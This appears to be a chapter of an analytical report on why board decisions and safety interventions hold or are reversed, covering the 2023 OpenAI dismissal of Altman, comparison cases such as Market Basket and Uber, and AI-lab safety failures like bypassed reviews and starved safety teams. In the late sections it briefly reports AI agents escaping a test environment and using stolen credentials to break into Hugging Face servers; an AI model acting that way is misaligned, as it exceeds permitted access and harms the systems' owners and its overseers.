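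Some colleagues also have more influence than others. Granovetter considered someone with a threshold of 50 per cent in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. She stays out if she gives everyone equal weight. But suppose 20 of the crowd are her friends, 15 of them have joined, and she counts each friend twice. She perceives 63 out of 120 as having joined, or 52.5 per cent, so she joins too. In a lab, a close collaborator's signature might similarly outweigh those of several strangers.

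The board can undo the effect of the job offer with a convincing explanation, even if it does not convince the whole company. In the last column of the table, it persuades only C and D that the dismissal was justified. Each of them would now leave only after four colleagues had left, so the departures stop at two. Persuading just one of them would not be enough. The board would also fail if it persuaded only the five most reluctant employees, F to J. Even if each of their thresholds rose by two, A to E would still leave, and the lab cannot do without five people.

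The explanation also has to come early, because once C and D have signed, persuading them helps only if they are willing to remove their names. A poor explanation might even lower thresholds, since the workplace experiments found that an inadequate excuse can be worse than none.

The example shows how an explanation could stop a cascade, but it is not evidence that one would have done so at OpenAI. Nobody can observe thresholds directly, and anyone can afterwards invent a set that fits the result. Granovetter also took people's preferences as given, so his model cannot show whether unfairness, money or fear determined how readily OpenAI's staff joined in.

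### From four resignations to 745 signatures

Brockman and the three researchers who resigned soon after Altman's dismissal evidently had very low thresholds. According to anonymous sources cited by Fortune (2023), Altman and Brockman were already sketching out a new company that Friday night and discussing which former colleagues to include. A start-up could have hired some favoured researchers, but probably not the whole staff.

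In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice, McCauley described calls about an "evil coup". These calls could have lowered thresholds by making the dismissal look illegitimate, and each listener would also have learned that at least two leaders were resisting. But McCauley was repeating what others had told the board, and it is unclear how many employees received a call or whether it changed their minds.

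Much of the coordination happened in public. On Sunday, Altman posted a photograph of himself with a guest pass to OpenAI's offices. A few hours earlier, he had written that he loved the team, and Brockman and Murati had replied with hearts. Murati and several others later posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman answered many of the posts with hearts, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reports that dozens of employees posted it and that some staff stayed up all night debating what to do. Posting a slogan is a much smaller commitment than resigning, but each post showed colleagues that one more person might be willing to go.

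Microsoft then gave the whole staff somewhere else to work. It hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and the employees who signed Monday's letter wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to resign and join Microsoft*. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, also offered to match the pay and shares of any OpenAI researcher who resigned (Fortune, 2023). But at Microsoft, staff could expect to keep the same colleagues and leaders, which greatly reduced the risk of being among the first to leave.

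Nadella testified that he hired the two men to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's company, xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News.

At one point on Monday, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed the letter. By the end of the day nearly everyone had signed, according to The Irish Times (2023). This looks like a cascade, though some people may have signed later only because they saw the letter later.

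Many of the employees who signed may not have meant to leave. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises a Business Insider report in which current and former employees described the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff. One said that nobody wanted to work there and called it the slowest of the major companies. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and one employee doubted that it would compensate them for the OpenAI shares they would lose. Signing therefore took less resolve than leaving, and far fewer than 745 people might have left. The directors could not know how many would go, and losing even half the staff would have been disastrous.

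### The share sale and the investors

Before the dismissal, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a valuation of about $86 billion. The Information reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, and conceivably more. If 770 employees had shared $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million, but former employees and other investors could sell too, and some employees held far more shares than others.

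By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they now expected the sale to fall through or go ahead at a lower valuation. That night the sale appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman back. Anyone hoping to sell could see that the money probably depended on his return.

Thrive was also leading the investors who were trying to reinstate Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The firm that was going to buy employees' shares therefore wanted the same outcome as most employees. Some investors considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that this would have made it harder for the company to raise money and seemed designed to make the directors resign. Fortune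 relayed a Forbes report, based on anonymous sources, of a plan for investors to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power.

Investors may also have helped to organise the staff. A reporter for Fortune understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the employees' letter. Other reporting attributes the effort to longtime employees who had a lot of influence and money at stake, and both accounts could be true. The venture capital firms had a further reason to want Altman back at OpenAI. They might have funded a new company led by him and Brockman, but not while both men worked for Microsoft.

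The directors still had formal authority. No investor could outvote them, and they could have kept control of OpenAI even if nearly all the staff had left. Toner had argued that even destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But Microsoft's offer weakened the safety case for holding out, because Altman and the staff could have continued the same work there with little delay, beyond the directors' control. Nadella testified that Microsoft would still have had its stake in the technology if OpenAI had imploded: "It all just doesn't disappear." McCauley told the court that the board reversed course once employees began siding with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the status quo, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

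### Why nearly everyone signed

Unfair process, money and fear of collapse could each explain the letter, but they lead to different predictions.

| Main motive | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Unfair process | Staff complain about missing evidence and notice, and a good explanation or an independent inquiry would satisfy most of them |
| Money | Employees with more shares sign sooner, and people who think poorly of Altman still want him back |
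| Fear of collapse | People sign even if they sympathise with the directors or care little about the share sale, and more of them do so as others commit to leaving |

The signers blamed the process, writing that it had "undermined our mission and company", as Tech.co's *Microsoft Hires Sam Altman, OpenAI Workers Threaten to Follow* reported. According to PYMNTS, they also complained that the board had provided no evidence for its allegations, although senior leaders had tried to address the board's concerns. Even Shear, the directors' choice for interim chief executive, said the process had "seriously damaged our trust" and promised to investigate it.

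But his promise did not stop people from signing, and the signers demanded the directors' resignations rather than an inquiry. The letter was also a bargaining move. Employees who cared mainly about their shares would still have had good reason to complain about the process, because that sounded better than complaining about money.

Skeet (2023) suggested in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* that OpenAI's employees might be more interested in profit than its board was designed to be. The amounts involved make this plausible. Sohail reports that base salaries typically started at $300,000, with shares worth $2 million over four years. One employee said Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake. This fits the financial explanation, though it is only one person's view. Nobody has published a comparison of how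 many shares people held and how soon they signed.

Some signers took a risk that money does not easily explain. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reported that several had work-dependent visas they could lose if they had to quit. Carter took their willingness to sign as evidence of loyalty to Altman. The risk may have been smaller than it sounds, because Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone and Benioff had specifically extended his offer to staff on American visas.

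Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who criticised the new board at the 2026 trial, gave the clearest evidence of fear. She testified that she signed only because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to AI safety. She understood Altman's return to be the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating. Musk's lawyers had called her, and she was explaining why she had signed two and a half years earlier, which was hard to reconcile with her criticisms of the company. But her reason is believable, partly because Murati and Sutskever also said they feared the company's destruction.

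Fear and money are hard to separate as motives, since a collapse would probably have made employees' shares worthless. Both grew stronger as the letter spread, because each new signature made a collapse more likely if the directors refused to resign. Even an employee who thought the directors had been right could have signed once enough colleagues had.

Fear of collapse is probably the best explanation for the almost unanimous support, because people who disagreed about Altman, safety and money could all share it. It does not explain how the revolt began, as there was little danger of collapse until people started to leave. The first resignations more likely came from loyalty to Altman and anger at how the board had treated him and Brockman, while the share sale gave many others a reason to join early. If so, a fairer and better explained decision might have stopped the cascade by changing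 the minds of fairly few people near the start. However, Murati heard the directors' reasons and was still the first to sign, which is a reason for caution.

### What a signature can't show

The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many employees thought the process was unfair. Campbell signed for a different reason. According to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner of OpenAI's safety team agreed that the directors should resign but did not sign, because he objected to some of the letter's details.

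Aschenbrenner said some employees also felt pressure to sign, and others told Business Insider the same. The list was public, so anyone could work out who hadn't signed, and by the final count only about 25 people hadn't. Those people would be working for Altman if he came back.

Aschenbrenner later said that before OpenAI dismissed him, a lawyer asked whether he was loyal to the company and what he had been doing during the crisis (Transformer, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). This is his side of a dispute, and the questioning came too late to have influenced anyone in November 2023. But if his account is accurate, employees who worried about standing out had some reason to.

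So few people refused to sign that comparing signers with non-signers would reveal little about either group's motives. A confidential survey on the Friday night, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, would have been much better evidence of what staff thought about the process.

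## Executive removals at other organisations

Altman's dismissal became famous because it failed. Boards often remove chief executives, and if staff complain for a week and then accept the decision, most outsiders soon forget it. Studying only the famous failures can therefore be misleading. Suppose 100 boards each remove a chief executive, 80 of them through a poor process, and one removal in ten collapses regardless of the process. A poor process will precede eight of the ten collapses and 72 of the 90 removals that held. That is 80% of each group, so the process made no difference, but someone who studied only the collapses might blame it.

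The same mistake is possible with bargaining power, so a fair comparison also needs removals that held despite opposition. The University of Virginia in 2012 and the supermarket chain Market Basket in 2014 both removed leaders who soon returned. American Apparel in 2014 and Uber in 2017 removed founders who never got the top job back. Market Basket is an especially useful case because it removed the same man again in 2025, and this time the decision held.

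### Two removals that failed

On 8 June 2012 Helen Dragas, who chaired the University of Virginia's governing board, and her deputy asked the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign. Dragas had spent several weeks speaking to board members one at a time, and only one had disagreed outright. The full board neither met to discuss her removal nor voted on it. Dragas and her deputy told Sullivan, who had not expected this, that a majority of the board wanted her out and that she had no support among the faculty. They gave her 24 hours to answer. She agreed to go because she thought a public fight would harm the university. The American Association of University Professors investigated, and *College and University Governance* (2013), its report, found that the board had ignored rules for evaluating a president that it had adopted only seven months earlier.

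The announcement mentioned a "philosophical difference of opinion". Sullivan told the inquiry that she did not know what this referred to, and that she and Dragas had agreed on the phrase because the press release needed a reason. Dragas gave senior administrators a fuller account the same day, citing tight finances, online teaching and the need for faster change. But three days later she declined to give the faculty more explicit reasons, saying they were confidential, and she did not publish a list of ten problems until 21 June. Her most frequent complaint was that Sullivan had no long-range plan, although the university had told Sullivan when it appointed her not to write one.

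The professors' demands grew while they waited. On 11 June the leaders of the faculty senate asked for a "full and candid explanation" and a meeting with the board. By 17 June they wanted Sullivan to stay and Dragas to resign, and the full senate had passed a vote of no confidence. This is better evidence that process mattered than anything from OpenAI, because the professors began by asking for reasons and had no shares to protect. But Sullivan had warned against deep cuts imposed from above, so some professors may also have been defending their departments.

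About 2,000 people joined a rally on 18 June, and at least as many came to another six days later. Tenure made it hard for the university to punish professors who spoke out, and the senate's chair doubted they would have been so persistent without it. The state provided less than 6 per cent of the university's budget, and some donors withdrew their support or threatened to. The provost told a packed meeting that he was wondering whether he could keep working there. On 22 June the dean whom the board had chosen as interim president suspended talks about taking the job. The same day, Virginia's governor told the board to settle the matter on 26 June or he would ask all its members to resign, though he did not tell them what to decide. The board reinstated Sullivan unanimously, 18 days after Dragas had asked her to resign.

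Dragas said that the board had done "the right thing, the wrong way". The AAUP inquiry rejected this, reasoning that the board had never properly examined Sullivan's performance and so could not have known whether removing her was right. The AAUP represents professors and favours consulting them, but the university's accrediting agency also put the university on warning for a year, partly over whether a minority of members could control the board. The board told the agency that the process had been "embarrassing and regrettable". According to the University of Virginia's *Agency Moves U.Va. Back to Unblemished Accreditation* (2013), the agency lifted the warning after the board changed its rules. Removing a president now requires two-thirds of all board members to vote for it at a meeting.

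The board of Market Basket, which had 71 stores and 25,000 employees in New England, dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, on 23 June 2014. Two branches of his family had fought over the company for decades, and his cousin's branch had won control of the board. The directors said he had failed to give them information, appear before them or meet them when asked, a complaint similar to the one OpenAI's directors made about Altman. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a Delaware judge's ruling on his second removal, Laster (2026) writes that Demoulas later admitted he had not given the directors the information they wanted. The board also accused him of business deals that benefited his side of the family. *What the Heck Happened at Market Basket?* (2014), a running account by Boston.com, notes that a retired judge had examined the deals in 2011 and found the terms of most of them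 "not outrageous".

Demoulas had much more warning than Sullivan or Altman, because the board had tried to dismiss him the year before and staff protests had helped delay it. The employees who rebelled in 2014 wanted his return, not a better explanation of his dismissal. They gave the board until 17 July to respond to their demand, and were unimpressed when it offered some of them a meeting the following week. They feared that the new managers would sell the chain or cut its generous pay and profit-sharing, and did not believe assurances that they would not.

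Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, but no rival had made these employees a similar offer. A full-time clerk earned $12 an hour when the state minimum was $8, so many employees would probably have lost money by leaving. They had power because they could stop the company from trading. OnLabor's *The Market Basket Strike* (2014) reports one organiser's account that only three of the 75 deliveries for 18 July had gone out by that afternoon. Fresh food ran short, customers boycotted the stores, and by one estimate sales fell by 95 per cent. The company fired eight managers who had led the protests, and about 5,000 workers turned out the next day. It then threatened to replace warehouse and office staff who stayed away, but few people came to its job fairs.

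The dispute ended on 27 August, when the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5 per cent of the company to Demoulas and his sisters for $1.6 billion. They sold because the boycott was destroying the value of their shares, not because they had changed their minds about him. Demoulas has said he had nothing to do with the revolt. Laster did not believe him, partly because Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the board dismissed him. If Laster is right, the walkout was partly planned in advance, so it is poor evidence of how staff react to an unfair process.

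Winning the dispute made Demoulas harder to supervise. He had once told the board that the company had "only one boss", and he went back to running it that way. At the later trial, he was asked about the directors who served after his return, and he could not think of anything he had wanted that they had voted against.

### Three that held

Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned as chief executive in June 2017, a week after announcing a leave of absence. Five major investors had demanded his resignation, and he agreed after "hours of discussion", TechSpot reported. More than 1,100 full-time employees backed a letter to the board in under 12 hours. The letter, published in BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back*, objected to his departure and also to the process, in which investors and directors had put pressure on him.

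Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return* reported that nearly 10 per cent of the workforce had signed the petition. They wanted Kalanick back "in an operational role", a smaller demand than restoring him as chief executive, and one venture capital investor supported them. Other employees were glad he had gone. One, who said "hell no" when asked about signing, told BuzzFeed News in *Uber Employees Are Circulating A Petition To Reinstate Travis Kalanick* that Kalanick had known about the company's cultural problems and ignored them.

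The clothing company American Apparel took longer to remove its founder, Dov Charney. In June 2014 the board suspended him and said it intended to dismiss him for cause after a 30-day "cure period", according to the press release in Shop-Eat-Surf-Outdoor's *American Apparel board moves to oust CEO* (2014). The directors attributed the decision to an investigation into alleged misconduct. One director told the Los Angeles Times that the decision had nothing to do with problems in the company's operations (*American Apparel ousts CEO; source says Dov Charney ‘will fight like hell’*, 2014).

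Dov Charney, the founder of American Apparel, held 27 per cent of its shares. Fortune's *Battle between Dov Charney and American Apparel may head to court* (2014) reported that his lawyer threatened to sue, calling the dismissal illegal because the board had not given the required 21 days' notice of his severance terms. *American Apparel fires Dov Charney for good (finally)* (Tsjeng, 2014) reported that a special committee investigated for six months and decided against reinstating him. The best-documented opposition came from Charney himself, so the case is a poor guide to what staff can achieve. It does show that a board can suspend a founder before finishing its inquiry.

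By 2025 the second removal at Market Basket had been building for years. Demoulas's three sisters, who together owned about 61 per cent of the company, had gradually replaced his allies on the board with outsiders. In August 2024 three outside directors gave him a list of problems to fix, including the lack of a budget and a succession plan. By January they thought he had made no progress. That month he asked each director in turn whether they would dismiss him despite the company's good results. Two said they would in some circumstances, and one of them then asked a retail executive about serving as interim chief executive.

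In the spring the directors heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. They did not verify these reports, but before acting they hired lawyers and three public relations firms and had letters and press statements drafted. On 28 May two directors handed Demoulas a letter suspending him with pay. The board also suspended his children and his main lieutenants. The same day, the company said publicly that it had credible allegations of a planned walkout, and a director told WBUR (2025) that an investigation had begun. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the board said wages, benefits and profit-sharing would not be immediately affected.

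The investigators interviewed Demoulas and other current and former employees. Their report concluded that he had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" a plan for a walkout and boycott if he lost his job. Mediation failed, and on 9 September the directors dismissed him at a meeting they had invited him to but he did not attend.

A website promoting Demoulas's cause published contact details for the directors and his sisters, who received death threats, and two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally staff. But customers and workers did not repeat what they had done in 2014. GBH News' *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025) reported that eight weeks after the suspensions, even two executives whom the company had fired were calling a boycott a matter of personal choice. In December, The Salem News (2025) found 22 checkout lines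 busy at one of the flagship stores. Laster ruled for the directors in April 2026, and Demoulas chose not to appeal but still called his dismissal unjust, as *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling* reported.

The directors prepared well, but they were not impartial. The law firm that investigated Demoulas was already advising them on how to deal with him and later represented them in court. One director told a reporter that Demoulas would reportedly rather "burn it all down" than lose control, but admitted at trial that he did not know who had told him this. Another edited meeting minutes to make Demoulas sound less willing to compromise, which Laster called "questionable". The ruling does not establish that the process was fair, because Laster only had to decide whether the directors had acted rationally and in good faith.

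### Process or power

| Case | Process | Explanation | Bargaining power of objectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2012 | Poor: no warning, hearing or vote of the full board | Vague at first, fuller but inaccurate later | Strong: tenured professors, donors and senior administrators | Reversed after 18 days |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Mixed: an open dispute and an earlier attempt, but staff had no say | Specific, but staff feared other motives | Very strong: workers, suppliers and customers stopped most trade | Reversed by a buyout after nine weeks |
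| OpenAI, 2023 | Poor: minutes of notice and no hearing | Almost none at first | Very strong: nearly all staff, with an offer from Microsoft | Reversed within five days |
| American Apparel, 2014 | Better: suspension, then a six-month inquiry | Alleged misconduct | Limited: Charney had 27 per cent of the shares | Held |
| Uber, 2017 | Poor: investors forced a resignation within hours | Officially his own decision, after months of turmoil | Weak: about a tenth of staff, who were divided | Held |
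| Market Basket, 2025 | Better, but not impartial: warnings, paid suspension, interviews and mediation | Reasons and promises about pay on the first day | Apparently strong beforehand, weak in practice | Held |

Bargaining power is a better predictor than process of whether a removal was reversed. Uber and Market Basket (2014) are the most informative cases because the two factors predict different outcomes in each. Uber's investors gave Kalanick only hours to respond, yet he left. Market Basket's directors had been in open dispute with Demoulas for at least a year before they removed him, yet the removal was reversed.

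The objectors' power came from several sources. Only OpenAI's staff had a rival employer ready to take all of them. Professors at Virginia were hard to dismiss, and Market Basket's warehouse workers and drivers could empty the shelves while still hoping to keep their jobs. A lab's board could therefore overlook the power of a small team that keeps its computers running if it asks only which researchers have other offers.

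It is easy to call objectors strong once they have won. Before May 2025, most people would probably have rated Market Basket's staff as very strong, because they had beaten a board before and the directors feared a repeat. If the staff were still as strong as in 2014, the second removal would be valuable evidence against the view that only money and power matter, because powerful objectors would have let stand a decision reached through a better process.

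The process had changed, but the directors had also suspended the people best placed to organise a walkout before one could start. In Granovetter's threshold model, this is like removing the first few rioters from a crowd. Many employees also remembered the hardship of the first revolt. A stocker told the Concord Monitor (2025) that she "went into panic mode" when she heard the news, and her roommate had been among the part-timers who lost work in 2014. Not all staff thought the new board was treating people well. In Chesto (2025), *What's happening inside Market Basket?*, two headquarters workers who supported Demoulas described the office as confusing and stressful, and one found it more hostile than in 2014. Fear and the directors' good planning explain the lack of a walkout at least as well as fairness does.

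Process and power also affect each other. Dragas expected the announcement at Virginia to be a one-day event. The professors had tenure from the start, but the board's position got worse over the following fortnight as donors protested and its interim president stepped back. A prompt and accurate explanation might have kept some of these people neutral. If so, part of the objectors' power came from the board's mistakes. This is less plausible for Market Basket in 2014, because staff wanted Demoulas back whatever the board told them.

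Uber's largest investors wanted the chief executive out, while OpenAI's investors wanted their company's chief executive back. This could explain the different results just as well as the number of staff who objected does. But owners' support is not always enough. The cousins who owned just over half of Market Basket backed the first removal and still had to give in.

Six cases are far too few to estimate how much either factor changes the odds. If someone picked three of the six at random and labelled their objectors "strong", they would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking exactly the three reversals. That match would be fairly impressive if the person labelling didn't know how each dispute ended, but anyone who assigns the labels now does. Two of the cases also involve the same man and company. Selection is still a problem too, because even the removals that held were unusual enough to attract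 national reporters.

The necessity claim, that no decision lasts without legitimacy, allows no exceptions, so even a few cases can count against it. It looks weaker after Market Basket in 2025, where an executive's removal stood even though some headquarters staff plainly rejected it. Uber is a less clear counterexample, because most employees did not sign the letter and may have thought Kalanick deserved to go.

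None of these boards removed anyone for safety reasons. They objected to a leader's strategy, secrecy or personal conduct, and investigators can check much of that by interviewing witnesses. A lab's directors may have to justify a removal by the harm a future model could do, which nobody has witnessed. But a safety reason could win them support from researchers who worry about the same risks, whereas few grocery clerks probably cared whether the directors saw a budget.

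Market Basket's suspension of Demoulas in 2025 was the closest any of these boards came to acting as a precaution. The directors acted on unverified reports because they thought another walkout would be disastrous. The stores stayed open, so the directors had three months to find out whether the reports were true. OpenAI's directors would not have had that long once staff had threatened to leave.

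## Release delays, training pauses and dismissals at AI labs

AI labs make decisions about models far more often than about chief executives. They can postpone a launch, pause part of a training run or cut off a model's internet access without anyone losing a job. These decisions seldom provoke an open revolt, but they can still fail, often without anyone outside the company noticing.

Safety interventions inside AI labs can fail in at least four ways. In a public reversal, management withdraws a decision because staff or partners object, as happened after Altman's dismissal in November 2023. In a bypass, the decision or rule stays in force but someone works around it. In starvation, a lab formally keeps a safety team but withholds the people or computing power it needs. In silence, employees who know about a problem keep quiet because they fear the consequences, so the people with formal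 authority never learn that they should step in.

### Google's ethics council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, mainly because of her record on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

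The council could not stop a product, so creating it was barely a safety intervention. But Google gave up a body meant to reduce risk because its own staff protested. Money does not explain the protest, since the council threatened nobody's pay or shares and no rival had offered the signers jobs. The signers thought James was unfit to judge the ethics of Google's products, so in Suchman's terms the council lacked moral legitimacy with them. A clearer explanation of its purpose would probably not have helped.

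Roughly 2 per cent of the 100,000 or so employees at Google's parent company signed the petition there, and Google gave way. Nearly 10 per cent of Uber's staff signed the petition for Kalanick and did not get him back. The outcomes probably differed because Google lost almost nothing by giving way, while Uber's investors would have had to take back a chief executive they had just forced out. A small protest can therefore be enough to reverse a safety decision that management does not much care about.

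### Bypass and starvation

A safety board can review only the models sent to it, so an executive can avoid a review without overruling the board, by persuading a colleague that no review is required. Murati described something like this in her 2026 deposition. She testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

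Harrison Dupré reports no reply from Altman or OpenAI to this accusation. In court, Altman denied trying to deceive the board, but he was speaking generally about his dealings with the directors. Murati testified under oath, though she now runs a competing company, and no court ruled on her claim. Her testimony is evidence of an attempt to bypass the model's review, but it doesn't establish that the model missed the review.

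If her account is right, Altman's own legitimacy made the attempt possible. Most employees would accept a chief executive's word that the lawyers had approved something, because it falls well inside what Barnard called the zone of indifference, the range of orders people accept without question. A safety board needs staff who take its reviews seriously enough to check such claims.

Outsiders have little chance of spotting a bypass. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company when the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board, had learned of the breaches. The office also asked whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations.

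The best-known case of a safety team being denied resources also comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting its 20 per cent.

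The promise was loosely worded. A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, spread over four years, could become a small share of the total as the company bought more chips, so it is hard to say exactly how large the shortfall was. But Leike was in a good position to know, and his public complaint supports the anonymous accounts.

Management can deprive a team of resources without announcing a decision, so the team's supporters have no single moment to object. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left the company himself, said the departures were not coordinated and described people "individually giving up". Hirschman expected this kind of exit, without protest, to put little pressure on management.

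Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a similar pattern at Meta and Google. Executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team and gradually cut its funding. Some members speak out, and the company then breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. This is a journalist's generalisation from a few cases, but it fits what happened to Superalignment.

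Bargaining power seems enough to explain the shortfall. Product teams wanted the same chips and could promise revenue in return, while the safety team could offer only a reduction in risk that nobody could measure. Perhaps more of OpenAI's staff would have defended the 20 per cent if they had seen it as a binding commitment, but there is no direct evidence of what they thought.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

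In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher.

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they denied acting outside the mandates of their jobs or leaking information about less monitorable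 AI designs to the press.

Each has described the reason the company gave them. Balesni's account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary co-written by people who help AI whistleblowers.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules |
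| Wang | Opening an executive's e-mail | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew about the work, and he took sensitive details out of what he shared |

OpenAI disputes this version. It said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

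The two sides disagree most about whether the rules were clear. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. If so, the company punished people for breaking rules that did not exist when they acted. If the policies were as clear as OpenAI said, the researchers' good intentions would matter much less. OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which information the three mishandled or which rule each broke.

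OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping quiet in public, since a detailed account might reveal the information it was trying to protect, and employers often avoid publishing accusations against former staff. But these reasons don't explain why it would keep the details from the people it accused. The researchers wrote that colleagues were circulating an allegation about a board-level memo, and that nobody had ever put this allegation to them. Korbak said that he was given his reason only verbally, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI gave the three less chance to respond than a careful employer would give someone accused of an ordinary breach.

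Koch points out that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president, Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with outside evaluators. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but it increased suspicion because colleagues who had no better explanation could easily infer one.

It is much less certain whether the dismissals made anyone else keep quiet. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become "afraid to speak", and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. These reports are plausible and come from people who know the staff well, but those people had just lost their jobs and were no longer in the building.

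Some employees did keep talking. In late November, more than two dozen people spoke to Mills about the risks of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). But people who fear for their jobs may well talk to a reporter while saying nothing to their managers, so this is only weak evidence against the researchers' claim. Comparing the number of safety concerns that OpenAI's staff raised internally before and after October would be more informative.

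Employees had worried for years about speaking out. In 2024, current and former staff of AI companies published a letter asking for protection if they warned the public about risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. A hotline can help someone report a single secret, but it does much less for a researcher whose daily work involves discussing incidents with outsiders and who no longer knows what is allowed.

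OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in a dispute over contact with outsiders. While at the company, he had written a memo about what he saw there. Zvi noted that more than a week after Aschenbrenner told his story publicly, OpenAI had not responded. When a company never explains such cases, staff have to guess the rule from who gets dismissed.

The three researchers ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff had posted in support of Altman in 2023. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now". Neither Chan nor Forlini reports that anyone threatened to resign, and OpenAI stood by its decision. The bargaining claim and the view that only money and power matter both predict this result. Three researchers could not threaten the company, however unfairly it had treated them, and their colleagues had no immediate reason to fear its collapse.

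### The July letter and the summer pauses

In July 2026, before those dismissals, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Nearly 400 of the signers worked at OpenAI. Wang had coined the term "pacing".

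The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies endorsed the letter within hours. Signing it was very different from signing the letter that demanded the OpenAI board's resignation, because nobody at Anthropic risked much by publicly agreeing with the chief executive. The signers also asked for a mechanism covering the whole industry. An engineer might support that and still object if their own lab stopped while its rivals carried on.

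On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. It also said it was slowing the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model posed critical cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety work.

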